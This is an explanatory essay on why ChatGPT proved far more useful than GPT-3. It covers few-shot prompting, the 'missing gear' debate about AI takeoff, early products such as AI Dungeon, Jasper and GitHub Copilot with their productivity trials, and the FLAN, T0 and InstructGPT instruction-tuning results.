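# Instruction Tuning and the Jump in Usefulness from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

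## GPT-3, its untapped abilities and the argument about one missing piece

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that produces text, which OpenAI released in 2020. ChatGPT, a closely related chat assistant, opened to the public in November 2022. Between the two releases, OpenAI built better underlying models, briefly trained them further to do what people ask, and put the result on a free web page. Users got far more out of ChatGPT than GPT-3, and people still disagree about which of those changes explain the difference.

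Some writers on AI have long argued that a machine can be nearly useless because it lacks one small part, then become very useful as soon as someone adds it. They have mostly relied on analogies to chimpanzees and feral children. If the extra training was such a part, the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT is a real example, and another cheap addition might produce a similar jump in usefulness.

### What GPT-3 does with a request

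GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's 175 billion weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t. This objective doesn't refer to a user, a request or a right answer. To write something, the software picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues report training the model on 300 billion tokens, about three fifths of them from a filtered crawl of the web and most of the rest from other web pages and books.

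Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, liked to use the prompt "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old" as an example. *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”* (Kahn, 2022) reported that GPT-3 might continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang. This is a reasonable prediction, because the prompt looks like an item from a list of writing exercises. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said the model is guessing at a pattern, "if this was text on a random webpage".

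Real outputs look much the same. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, and it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked what a certain list in a piece of code was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options without giving an answer. They chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not handpick the outputs. GPT-3 often continued a request instead of answering it, but not always, and they note that it answers the code question about half the time.

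A user who understands this can change the text that the model continues. Suppose the text gives the topic "why the sky is blue" followed by two simple sentences that a child could follow, does the same for volcanoes, and ends with the topic "the moon landing". The most likely continuation is now two simple sentences about the moon landing. This is a few-shot prompt, which gives the model several worked examples before the real question. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens would hold, without changing any weights.

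Brown and colleagues explain most clearly why examples help when they discuss LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the answer must be exactly one word, so a language model also assigns probability to other valid continuations. When they recast the test as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with several solved examples, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%. With only one example, it dropped to 72.5%. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, so it helps only if the model is already good enough to pick up the pattern.

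The third way to pose the request is the chat format, which lays out text as marked turns between a user and an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic used this format to get assistant behaviour without extra training. Their models had up to 52 billion parameters and were the same kind of next-word predictor as GPT-3. The team placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, about 4,600 words in all, which two of them had written ad hoc. The moon-landing request then appears as the latest human turn in a long transcript, where the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. The software stops when the model produces the label that opens the next human turn. The models often avoided harmful behaviour too, although none of the 14 conversations contained a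 refusal. One limit the team saw was that a model imitating an assistant may also wrongly imply that it can book a flight.

### What it means to say that the model can do it

The original GPT-3 is a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its weights. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses, so that the model does what users ask. In the broad sense, the term also includes training on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several outputs for the same request, and developers train a second model to predict those rankings. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

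On WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 answered 14.4% of the questions correctly with no examples in the prompt, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many, using the same weights each time. The highest score beats the 37.4% of T5-11B, a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for such questions. Saying that a model can do a task may mean that it does the task when simply asked, or that somebody can get it to do the task, and for GPT-3 the difference was large. A latent capability is something a model does not do when simply asked but can be made to do with little or no further training. Elicitation is getting the model to do it, whether by prompting, light training or surrounding software.

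Writing good prompts took skill. When Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted a prompt that would put GPT-3 into an instruction-following mode, two of them competed to find the best one, spending an hour each. An ordinary customer would have known less about how to start.

Latent capability is also hard to measure, because prompting can understate or overstate it. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, where random guessing gives 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings without success, but the right prompt may simply not have been found, so the result does not show that the ability was missing. Examples in a prompt may also teach the model a new ability as well as reveal an existing one, and the same researchers left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Examples do not always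 help, either. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, they raised GPT-3's score only from 51.4% to 51.5%.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes instruction tuning as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out through prompting alone. It cites the small scale of the extra training, which used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training and so left little room to teach anything new. This is an inference, since a small amount of training can sometimes teach a new skill, but it does make instruction tuning a good candidate for the small missing piece that had limited GPT-3's usefulness.

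### The missing gear and the secret sauce

That idea is called the "missing gear" in the debate over AI takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. *Missing gear for intelligence*, an undated wiki page, defines it as the argument that the final piece of development is small but produces a discontinuity when added. The page quotes AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that a few simple gears may make up 2% of a machine's mass, but removing them reduces its performance by far more than 2%. His example was the feral child, whose brain lacks only what other people would have passed on. More recently, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows that any of a dozen different factors could turn out to be the "missing piece".

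The secret sauce argument also predicts a leap, but for a different reason. According to *Secret sauce for intelligence*, from the same wiki, its proponents believe that intelligence is simple and understandable and that progress towards it comes in a few large lumps. The last piece would then be a major breakthrough, whereas a missing gear can be boring. Instruction tuning was boring in this sense, since fine-tuning was already the most common way to use language models when GPT-3 appeared. The GPT-3 story is therefore poor evidence for a secret sauce.

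AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological progress, examined both ideas in 2018 under other names. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the secret sauce argument "one algorithm", which says that if intelligence is simple, people may find it in very few steps, each worth a great deal. The closest match to the missing gear is its "payoff thresholds" argument, in which steady improvement can bring a sudden gain in usefulness. For example, boats may improve smoothly, but they are no use for reaching the next island until one can travel that far. Similarly, half of a word processor is not a useful forerunner of a complete one.

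The group found neither argument convincing. Leaps worth more than about ten years of earlier progress are rare in any technology, and the group had verified about five. It also had an economic objection to the argument from payoff thresholds. If guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so value for money would hardly jump.

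This is a good objection if the manufacturers know where the threshold is. The wiki page on the missing gear raises the question of whether AI Impacts assumes they do. If nobody knows that the next small step matters, nobody bids up its price, and a cheap step with a large payoff can go untaken for years.

### When skills multiply

The missing-piece argument depends on how skills combine. An example with made-up numbers can compare two cases for an assistant with three skills, each scored from 0 to 1. In the first case, the assistant's usefulness is the product of the scores, and in the second it is their sum.

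| Model | Knowledge | Writing | Following requests | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, untuned | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| Weak, tuned | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.032 | 1.20 |
| Strong, untuned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.032 | 1.65 |
| Strong, tuned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 2.40 |

Tuning the strong model multiplies the product by 16 but raises the sum by less than 50%. When skills are added, tuning contributes the same 0.75 to weak and strong models, and a weakness in one skill doesn't reduce what the others contribute.

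Because usefulness here is a product, the latest improvement will look like the cause of nearly all the gain, even though both improvements contribute equally. Usefulness grows 256-fold from the weak untuned model to the strong tuned one, with a factor of 16 from better knowledge and writing and another factor of 16 from request-following. Whichever improvement comes first raises usefulness only from 0.002 to 0.032, while whichever comes second raises it from 0.032 to 0.512.

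Real skills do not multiply this neatly, and a person can often supply a skill that a machine lacks. AI Impacts makes a similar point against the claim that a system needs a minimum of every skill before it can replace a human at a task. It argues that the system usually doesn't have to replace the human all at once. A few-shot prompt supplies some of the missing skill in this way. If an expert's prompt raises request-following from 0.05 to 0.6, the expert already gets 0.384 from the strong untuned model. Tuning then adds only a third to that, compared with a sixteenfold gain for people who just type their question.

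Abrupt results can also occur without a missing piece. The LessWrong essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives the example of computer chess, where engines gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, but ten years later could expect to lose 90%. These figures are rough, since that swing takes about 760 points by the standard rating formula and ten years at 50 points a year gives only 500. Still, steady progress can clearly overtake a fixed rival within a few years.

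A jump in usefulness, then, is weak evidence until one knows what else changed and how things were going before. Four questions do most of the sorting:

1. Was the underlying model the same before and after? If a better base model arrived together with the tuning, the tuning will collect credit for both.
2. Was one addition enough? The argument is about a single piece. A new kind of training, a chat window and a price of zero are three, and a case in which all of them had to come together is a different story.
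3. Did usefulness rise, and not only attention? Sign-ups and headlines measure interest. Better evidence is that people finish work faster, or that judges who compare two outputs prefer the new one.
4. Was the rise quicker than the earlier trend? Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whom *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* quotes, uses "discontinuity" for one system doing much better than a previous system, and her group measures the gap in years of earlier progress. That requires a measure with a history. The group sets aside anything that starts from zero, because on the first day of production even the number of Xootr scooters in the world made an infinite leap.

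## AI Dungeon, the GPT-3 API and GitHub Copilot, 2019 to 2022

In spring 2019 Nick Walton, a student at Brigham Young University in Utah, built AI Dungeon at a hackathon. It is a text adventure like those of the 1970s, in which players typed commands such as "go west", but a language model makes up the story as the player goes. The first version used GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, in a small size with 117 million weights. On each turn the software gave the model the opening prompt, the last block of story and the player's last action, and the model wrote the next block, according to Boing Boing's *AI Dungeon offers infinite, baffling adventures created with GPT-2* (2019). The sentences made sense individually but did not form coherent paragraphs. Several thousand people played the game anyway, according to TechBuzz News' *AI Dungeon Maker Latitude Raises $3.3 Million to Create Endless Gaming*.

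In December 2019 Walton moved the game to the full GPT-2 and gave the code away. Running it took some technical effort, but 100,000 people played in the first week, by Walton's count in Publishers Weekly's *AI Storytelling Game May Expand Publishing's Horizons* (2020). Walton's company, Latitude, then got early access to GPT-3 and began switching players over. Walton said players "could tell very clearly" that the model had changed, and many offered to pay for the new one. Janelle Shane, an AI researcher who had once played the game as a goose, tried again in July 2020 and found it much better at remembering the wings and beak. By the end of August, players could pay $10 a month for the new model, and the game had more than a million monthly users. The game itself had changed far less than the model, so most of the improvement came from the model. OpenAI had trained neither GPT-2 nor the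 original GPT-3 to follow instructions.

### Products that suited next-word prediction

A text adventure is one of the easiest tasks for a base model. The transcript is already a story, so the most likely continuation is more of the story, and an unexpected continuation counts as a plot twist. GPT-3 tends to drift away from requests, which ruins an answer about the moon landing but does little harm to a game. When a reporter from Publishers Weekly played a journalist sending an article to an editor, the game had the editor turn the article into a book and made the journalist famous, which works as a plot but would be useless as a response to an actual request.

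OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 through an application programming interface (API), which let other companies' software use the model. In *OpenAI API*, OpenAI (2020) called it a "text in, text out" interface that customers could program by showing it a few examples of what they wanted, a technique known as few-shot prompting. Customers had to apply for access, and by September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications.

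The rules discouraged customers from building anything like a general assistant. OpenAI reviewed each product before launch and asked, among other things, how open-ended it was. The company considered products especially easy to misuse if they let people generate large amounts of text from arbitrary prompts, and safer if they limited the topic, the length or who could use them. A text box where anyone could type anything would have been about as open-ended as a product can get. So in 2020, OpenAI's own policy was an obstacle to something like ChatGPT, as was the state of the models.

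In March 2021, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported that more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and it was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. One app summarised customer feedback, another searched news archives and a third supplied dialogue for a virtual character. Abran Maldonado, who worked with many first-time developers, said in the same post that the most successful were great communicators who could "unlock the nuances of prompt design". Using GPT-3 well still required skill at prompting, but a developer could now write the prompts once for all of an app's users.

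Jasper built a large business on doing this for marketers. Its founders had just laid off half the staff of an earlier startup when they began exploring GPT-3 in October 2020, according to Contrary Research. In January 2021 they launched a tool that wrote copy for Facebook and Google ads from templates. The customer fills in a few fields, and the software puts them into a prompt that someone skilled has already written. The customer then sees several drafts and discards the bad ones. By the end of the first year, Jasper had annual recurring revenue (current monthly subscription income multiplied by twelve) of $42.5 million. Jasper's chief executive, Rogenmoser (2022), reported more than 70,000 paying subscribers and a valuation of $1.5 billion in *Jasper Announces $125M Series A Funding Round*.

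*AI writing goes enterprise*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts Jasper's recurring revenue at $72 million by November 2022 and its rival Copy.ai's at $10 million. Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023) describes documents in which OpenAI projected total revenue of just under $30 million for that year. Recurring revenue is a rate at one moment, while OpenAI's figure covers a whole year. But Jasper's rate was already above $40 million when the year began, so Jasper very likely took in more money in 2022 than OpenAI, whose model it was reselling. Customers were evidently willing to pay for a product that handled the prompting for them.

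OpenAI offered instruction-following models on the same API from January 2021, the month Jasper launched, which weakens Jasper as evidence about untuned models. Sacra says both writing tools generated text with fine-tuned GPT-3, which could mean a model trained on ad copy, instructions or both. It is unknown how much of their growth in 2022 came from the original GPT-3.

### How Copilot hid the prompt

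GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, tried a chatbot first. *Inside GitHub* (GitHub, 2023) recounts how the company's engineers tested GPT-3 in 2020 on self-contained programming problems. The model solved about half of them at first, and soon more than 90%. The engineers built a prototype that answered programmers' questions with runnable code, then tried putting the model inside the code editor. After that, said Albert Ziegler, one of the engineers, "the whole static question-and-answer modality was forgotten".

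This is the closest the period comes to a direct comparison of chat and completion on a model without instruction tuning. Ziegler says completion was more interactive and useful in almost every situation, though the chat version was only a prototype and Ziegler does not say its answers were bad. Still, a chat window by itself was evidently no great improvement.

The editor tool became GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. It ran on Codex, a family of OpenAI models built from GPT. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI further trained GPT models with up to 12 billion weights on code from 54 million public repositories. The models were still trained to predict the next token, using files of code rather than requests paired with good responses.

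This training added much more than instruction tuning is supposed to. On HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten programming problems graded by automatic tests, GPT models scored near 0%. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) reports that a version of Codex with extra training on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7% in one attempt each. (GitHub's own test problems must have been easier, or its engineers counted several attempts.) Chen and colleagues were also surprised to find that starting from GPT's weights made training faster but gave no better final result than starting from scratch. They guessed that the code dataset was so large that the head start no longer mattered. If so, most of Codex's skill came from the code rather than from abilities GPT-3 already had. Copilot therefore fails as an example of a missing piece, since the underlying model did not stay the same.

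GitHub Copilot is a very good example of hidden prompting because the programmer never sees the prompt. John Berryman, a researcher at GitHub, describes the model as "just a document completion model" and the craft as building a "pseudo-document" whose natural continuation is what the programmer wants. According to GitHub's *How GitHub Copilot is getting better at understanding your code* (2023), the software picks out relevant snippets from the current file and elsewhere while the programmer types, then ranks, filters and assembles them into a prompt.

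Early versions of Copilot sometimes suggested Python at the top of a new file in a C# project. The prompt contained almost nothing to indicate the language, so the model defaulted to a popular one. GitHub's engineers added a line naming the language. A month later they found that including the file's path worked much better, because a name like "connectiondatabase.py" indicates both the language and the subject. Later they added similar-looking text from other files open in the editor, which greatly increased the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. All of these changes were elicitation, which engineers did without altering the model's weights, on behalf of users who may never have heard of a prompt.

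Programmers still accepted only 26% of Copilot's suggestions, as ITPro's *GitHub makes Copilot generally available despite weak effectiveness* pointed out at the time. But rejecting a suggestion takes little effort. It appears in place as "ghost text", and in a GitHub talk that AI Engineer summarises, the speaker says this leaves the programmer with only a small decision about whether it is what they want. Autocomplete can therefore save time even when about three in four suggestions are rejected, a failure rate that would leave a question-answering assistant with few users.

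GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot in June 2021 and released Copilot to all individual developers on 21 June 2022, at $10 a month. GitHub (2022) said that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview over those twelve months, and that in files where Copilot was switched on, it was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python.

### What the Copilot experiments measured

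Copilot also provides the best evidence from this period that usefulness rose along with attention. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, ran a controlled trial in May and June 2022, just before the general release. They hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly chose 45 of them to have access to Copilot. All of them had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. Pay fell from $160 for finishing in under half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The clock stopped when the code passed all twelve tests.

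Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the control group 161, a 55.8% reduction. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The difference in completion rates was too small to distinguish from chance, and the trial did not measure code quality. Three of the four authors worked at Microsoft or GitHub.

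The task also suited Copilot, because a toy web server is a standard exercise and public repositories presumably contain many versions of it. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, cites a test in which Copilot cut the effort of building an app by about 70% for simple tasks and 20% for more complex ones, which suggests that the gain shrinks as the work gets harder. An experiment at ANZ Bank found an average gain of 42.36%, according to *Dear Diary* (2024). Another experiment, by Vaithilingam and colleagues in 2022, found no significant difference in completion time.

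Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their ordinary work instead of a set exercise. They used data from Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, each of which had given Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. Their main measure was the number of pull requests, which are finished pieces of code submitted for review, such as a new feature, that a developer completed each week.

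Cui and colleagues compared all developers who had early access to Copilot with all those who didn't. Many developers with access ignored the tool, so comparing users with non-users would have mixed up its effect with differences between the people. The researchers then divided the difference in output by the difference in take-up. In a hypothetical case where early access raised a group's output by 5% and its take-up by 20 percentage points, the estimated gain for each extra user would be 25%. They also gave more weight to the weeks when the gap in take-up was widest.

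| Trial | Period | Developers | Change with Copilot | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, one set task | May–June 2022 | 95 | 55.8% less time (95% interval 21–89%) | Codex, not instruction-tuned |
| Cui and colleagues, Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,746 | 27.4% more pull requests (standard error 12.9) | Codex, not known to be instruction-tuned |
| Cui and colleagues, Accenture | July–Dec 2023 | 320 | 17.9% more (standard error 18.7) | Probably Codex's successor, tuning not stated |
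| Cui and colleagues, electronics manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,054 | 54.0% more (standard error 42.6) | Probably Codex's successor, tuning not stated |

Combining the three companies gives a 26% increase with a standard error of 10.3, or roughly 6% to 46%. Only the Microsoft result is statistically significant on its own. At Accenture, the share of attempts to compile code that succeeded fell by 17%, so some of the extra output there may have been trial and error. It also matters which model Copilot was using. In March 2023 GitHub (2023) still described Copilot as made with Codex, but in late July, in *Smarter, more efficient coding*, it announced a model that "goes beyond" Codex, without saying how OpenAI had trained it. The evidence that a model without instruction tuning made professionals faster therefore comes from the freelancers and Microsoft. Those two trials show that such a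 model could be useful at work, but they don't establish how useful.

In September 2022 Microsoft emailed about 900 developers to offer them Copilot, and only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. It was free for them, required no knowledge of prompting, and worked in the editor they already used. In February 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI famous, Microsoft sent two reminders, and take-up reached 42.5% within two weeks. By April so many people in the control group were asking for access that the company ended the trial early. GitHub had improved Copilot somewhat in the meantime, but that doesn't explain a fivefold rise in take-up, which happened because most of those developers had simply ignored the tool before.

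### Steady growth or small niches

| Date | Product | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2019 | AI Dungeon | 100,000 players in a week | Publishers Weekly |
| Aug 2020 | AI Dungeon | Over 1 million monthly users | Publishers Weekly |
| Early 2021 | AI Dungeon | 1.5 million monthly users | TechBuzz News |
| Mar 2021 | GPT-3 API | Over 300 apps, 4.5 billion words a day | OpenAI |
| End of 2021 | Jasper | $42.5 million recurring revenue | Contrary Research |
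| June 2022 | Copilot | 1.2 million developers over a year of free preview | GitHub |
| July 2022 | Copilot | Over 400,000 subscribers | Microsoft (2022) |
| Oct 2022 | Jasper | Over 70,000 paying subscribers | Rogenmoser |
| Nov 2022 | Jasper | $72 million recurring revenue | Sacra |
| 2022 | OpenAI, whole company | Just under $30 million revenue (projected) | Kahn |

The numbers increase, but there are too few of them to establish a trend. No product has more than three figures on the same measure, and the API has only one. Even the repeated measures are unreliable. In June 2020 a post on the news site Slashdot, shirappu's *Can AI Design Games?*, gave AI Dungeon 1.5 million players, apparently counting everyone who had ever tried it, and the same number appeared months later as a count of monthly users. Copilot's 400,000 subscribers came five weeks after a release that included a 60-day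 free trial, according to SiliconANGLE's *GitHub's AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022), so many of them had not yet paid.

The closest thing to a time series of usefulness is the share of Copilot's suggestions that programmers accepted. *The future of programming* reports that this share rose from 27% in June 2022 to 30% in September and 35% in December. Much of the rise came before ChatGPT, and better models and better hidden prompts both contributed. The figures cover only six months of one product, but they are consistent with a gradual increase in usefulness.

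On one reading, language models became steadily more useful from 2019 onwards, few people outside the field noticed, and ChatGPT drew attention to progress that had already happened. AI Dungeon's players could feel the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, marketers were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on tools that used them, and programmers were finishing work faster. Even people who benefited underestimated the effect. Freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues estimated that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35% on average, although they had finished in less than half the time.

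The other reading is that these were niche products, kept small by the lack of a general interface. Each one worked because its designers had found a kind of document that base models continue well, but the design that worked for AI Dungeon didn't help anyone write a cover letter. TechBuzz News called the game one of the only ways for a novice to try GPT-3. Jasper's growth had also slowed before ChatGPT appeared. It added $42.5 million of recurring revenue in its first year and about $30 million in the following eleven months. Copilot attracted about as many people in its year of free preview as ChatGPT did in its first week.

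The first reading is right about niche products whose task was already to continue a document. Better models and better hidden prompts improved these products over several years, and the gains did not need instruction tuning to begin. But those gains are little evidence of how well models handled everyday requests from ordinary users. No widely used product before ChatGPT depended on handling such requests well, so there is no earlier trend to compare ChatGPT with.

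Jasper's later history favours the second reading. Sacra reports that revenue at Jasper and Copy.ai went flat or fell after ChatGPT's launch, as individuals and small businesses cancelled subscriptions of about $50 a month. Copilot kept growing, to 1.3 million paid subscribers by January 2024 according to Microsoft, although GitHub had announced chat features by then. A general assistant could replace a set of writing templates more easily than a tool built into a code editor. A large complication is that ChatGPT was also free, and many of Jasper's customers might have left for any free product that wrote passable ad copy.

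## FLAN and T0: instruction tuning on academic tasks

The products of 2019 to 2022 worked around GPT-3's trouble with plain requests. In autumn 2021, two research groups tried to fix it through training. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced FLAN, a model developed at Google. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) introduced T0, developed by researchers from the AI company Hugging Face, Brown University and many other institutions. "Zero-shot" means that the prompt contains a request but no worked examples, which is how most people would use an assistant.

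### Turning a dataset into instructions

The FLAN and T0 groups rewrote existing datasets as requests with responses, instead of collecting new answers from people. Researchers had spent years building these datasets to train and test language software.

One such dataset, CommitmentBank, pairs short passages with statements and labels whether each statement follows from its passage. In one passage, a woman talks about watching television while she rides her bike and adds that she can't say she really enjoys it. The paired statement, "she really enjoys it", is labeled wrong. Google's template turns this record into a request containing the passage, a question that starts "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that" and ends with the statement, and three options: yes, no, and it's impossible to say. The model learns to respond "No".

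Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets, which they sorted into 12 types of task, such as translation, summarisation and judging whether a review is positive. Up to three of the templates reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. Sanh and colleagues also used 62 datasets and 12 types of task, though not the same ones. They invited other researchers to write the prompts and encouraged them to be creative. In one prompt, for example, the user is an administrator of the question site Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

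A model tuned on a task should get better at that task, so improvement there would show little about whether it can follow instructions in general. Both groups therefore tested their models on whole types of task that they had left out of the tuning. The CommitmentBank question is an example of natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To test FLAN on inference, Wei and colleagues removed every inference dataset from the training mix. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar. They repeated this with a fresh copy of the model for each type of task they tested. Sanh and colleagues trained one main model on 39 datasets and held out four types of task at once, including inference.

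### Gains on unfamiliar tasks

FLAN started from a Google base model with 137 billion weights. Instruction tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each. That is about 246 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the original training. The tuning took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

Without examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on 10 it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had examples. These counts use whichever template did best on a separate set of questions. The base models also differ, since the collection of text used to train Google's was almost five times as large as GPT-3's. This table of Wei and colleagues' results gives a more informative comparison, between FLAN and its own base model.

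| Held-out test | Base model, no examples | Base model, with examples | FLAN, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU, a translation score out of 100) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA, % correct) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Positive or negative text (SST-2, % correct; guessing gives 50) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Inference (ANLI round 1, % correct; guessing gives 33.3) | 39.6 | 39.0 | 47.7 |

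In the French, trivia and sentiment tests, the tuned model did almost exactly as well without examples as the base model did with a few in the prompt. One would expect this if tuning releases latent capability. The tuning benefits users who ask without giving examples. It also improved translation into Romanian, but giving the base model examples still worked better.

The inference result is harder to explain this way. Giving the base model five examples did not improve its score, but tuning it on other kinds of task added eight points. Tuning may have taught the model something new. Or the examples may have failed to bring out an ability it already had, since Wei and colleagues reused prompts written for GPT-3 without trying to improve them for their own model.

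The base model handled ordinary instructions worse than the table suggests, because its scores there come from prompts designed to look like text it could continue. When Wei and colleagues gave it the instructions they used for FLAN, it scored near zero on most tasks that required writing. Asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued in English with "The dog runs after the cat".

T0 has 11 billion weights, a sixteenth as many as GPT-3, but it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. The same base model without the tuning scored lower than T0 on all 11. Sanh and colleagues also tried ten wordings of one inference test on GPT-3. The wording from OpenAI's paper gave 58.8% accuracy, and the other nine gave a median of 53%, where guessing gives 50%. A customer who phrased the question in their own way would probably have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't do the task.

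Instruction tuning helped little on tasks that already amounted to continuing a text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible next sentence, T0 scored 34% with instructions in the prompt and 58% without them. These results fit the success of AI Dungeon and Copilot, which used models without instruction tuning.

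Wei and colleagues tested whether training on many tasks would have helped as much without instructions by tuning copies of the model on the same data in other forms. With bare inputs and outputs, the average score on four held-out types of task was 37.3. Putting the name of the task and dataset before each input raised it to about 47, and full instructions raised it to 55.2. The instructions therefore accounted for a good part of the gain. Performance also kept improving as they added more types of task to the training mix, up to the seven they tried.

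### Large models gained and small ones got worse

Wei and colleagues repeated the tuning on five sizes of base model, from 422 million to 137 billion weights. It clearly improved performance on held-out tasks for the two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion weights, but reduced it for the three with 8 billion or fewer.

If tuning only releases ability a model already has, a small model should gain less from it, but that alone doesn't explain why a small model would get worse. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up the small models' capacity, while the large models had room left to learn to follow instructions in general. They did not test this explanation, and they compared model sizes on only one set of held-out tasks.

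*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) cites this result when it lists instruction following among the abilities that appear only in large models. T0 is evidence against that view, because Sanh and colleagues found gains with as few as 3 billion weights. They suggest this may be because their base model had first learned to fill in missing words in a text, which they consider a much more effective way to train, and because their prompts were more varied. OpenAI later got clear gains from human-written data with only 1.3 billion weights, and *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion kept improving as its instruction data grew to 50,000 examples. However, the 2025 study scored answers to general requests and did not hold out types of task from training.

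The threshold somewhere between 8 and 68 billion weights is therefore probably specific to Google's recipe. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) argues more broadly that better data or training can bring an ability within reach of smaller models. FLAN's result still shows that the same tuning data can greatly improve one base model and make another worse. A tuned model's usefulness therefore comes partly from its base model, even when only the tuning has just changed.

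### OpenAI's test on real requests

Academic tests are a poor guide to what customers want. OpenAI could check this because it had many prompts from people using its API. For their paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's own instruction-tuned models, Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of the full-size GPT-3 on FLAN's data and another on T0's, using about 900,000 examples for each. Contractors rated the models' responses to customers' prompts on a scale of 1 to 7. The underlying model was the same in every case, so differences in the ratings must come from the tuning or the prompt.

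Both copies outperformed plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt that had won OpenAI's prompt-writing contest. Training on nearly a million academic examples improved GPT-3 about as much as an hour of skilled prompt-writing, which was still a real gain for customers without that skill.

OpenAI had also tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, or responses that contractors wrote by hand, for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors preferred the FLAN copy's output to this version's only 29.8% of the time, and the T0 copy's only 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues describe the two copies as "slightly worse", which seems to understate the difference. More of the same data would probably not have closed the gap, because the FLAN copy's scores from an automatic scorer, trained to predict contractors' preferences, levelled off after 400,000 examples.

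Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons. First, academic datasets mostly cover tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. About 57% was open-ended writing and brainstorming, such as a short story about a bear at the beach or five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. A dataset whose correct responses are often single words, such as "No" or "dirt", provides little training in writing a story. Second, it is hard to cover the range of things that real users type, even with a large collection of academic datasets.

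FLAN's failures support the second reason. Wei and colleagues report that FLAN could not return the second word of a sentence. When they asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish instead. These requests are simple, but they differ from the tasks in its training data.
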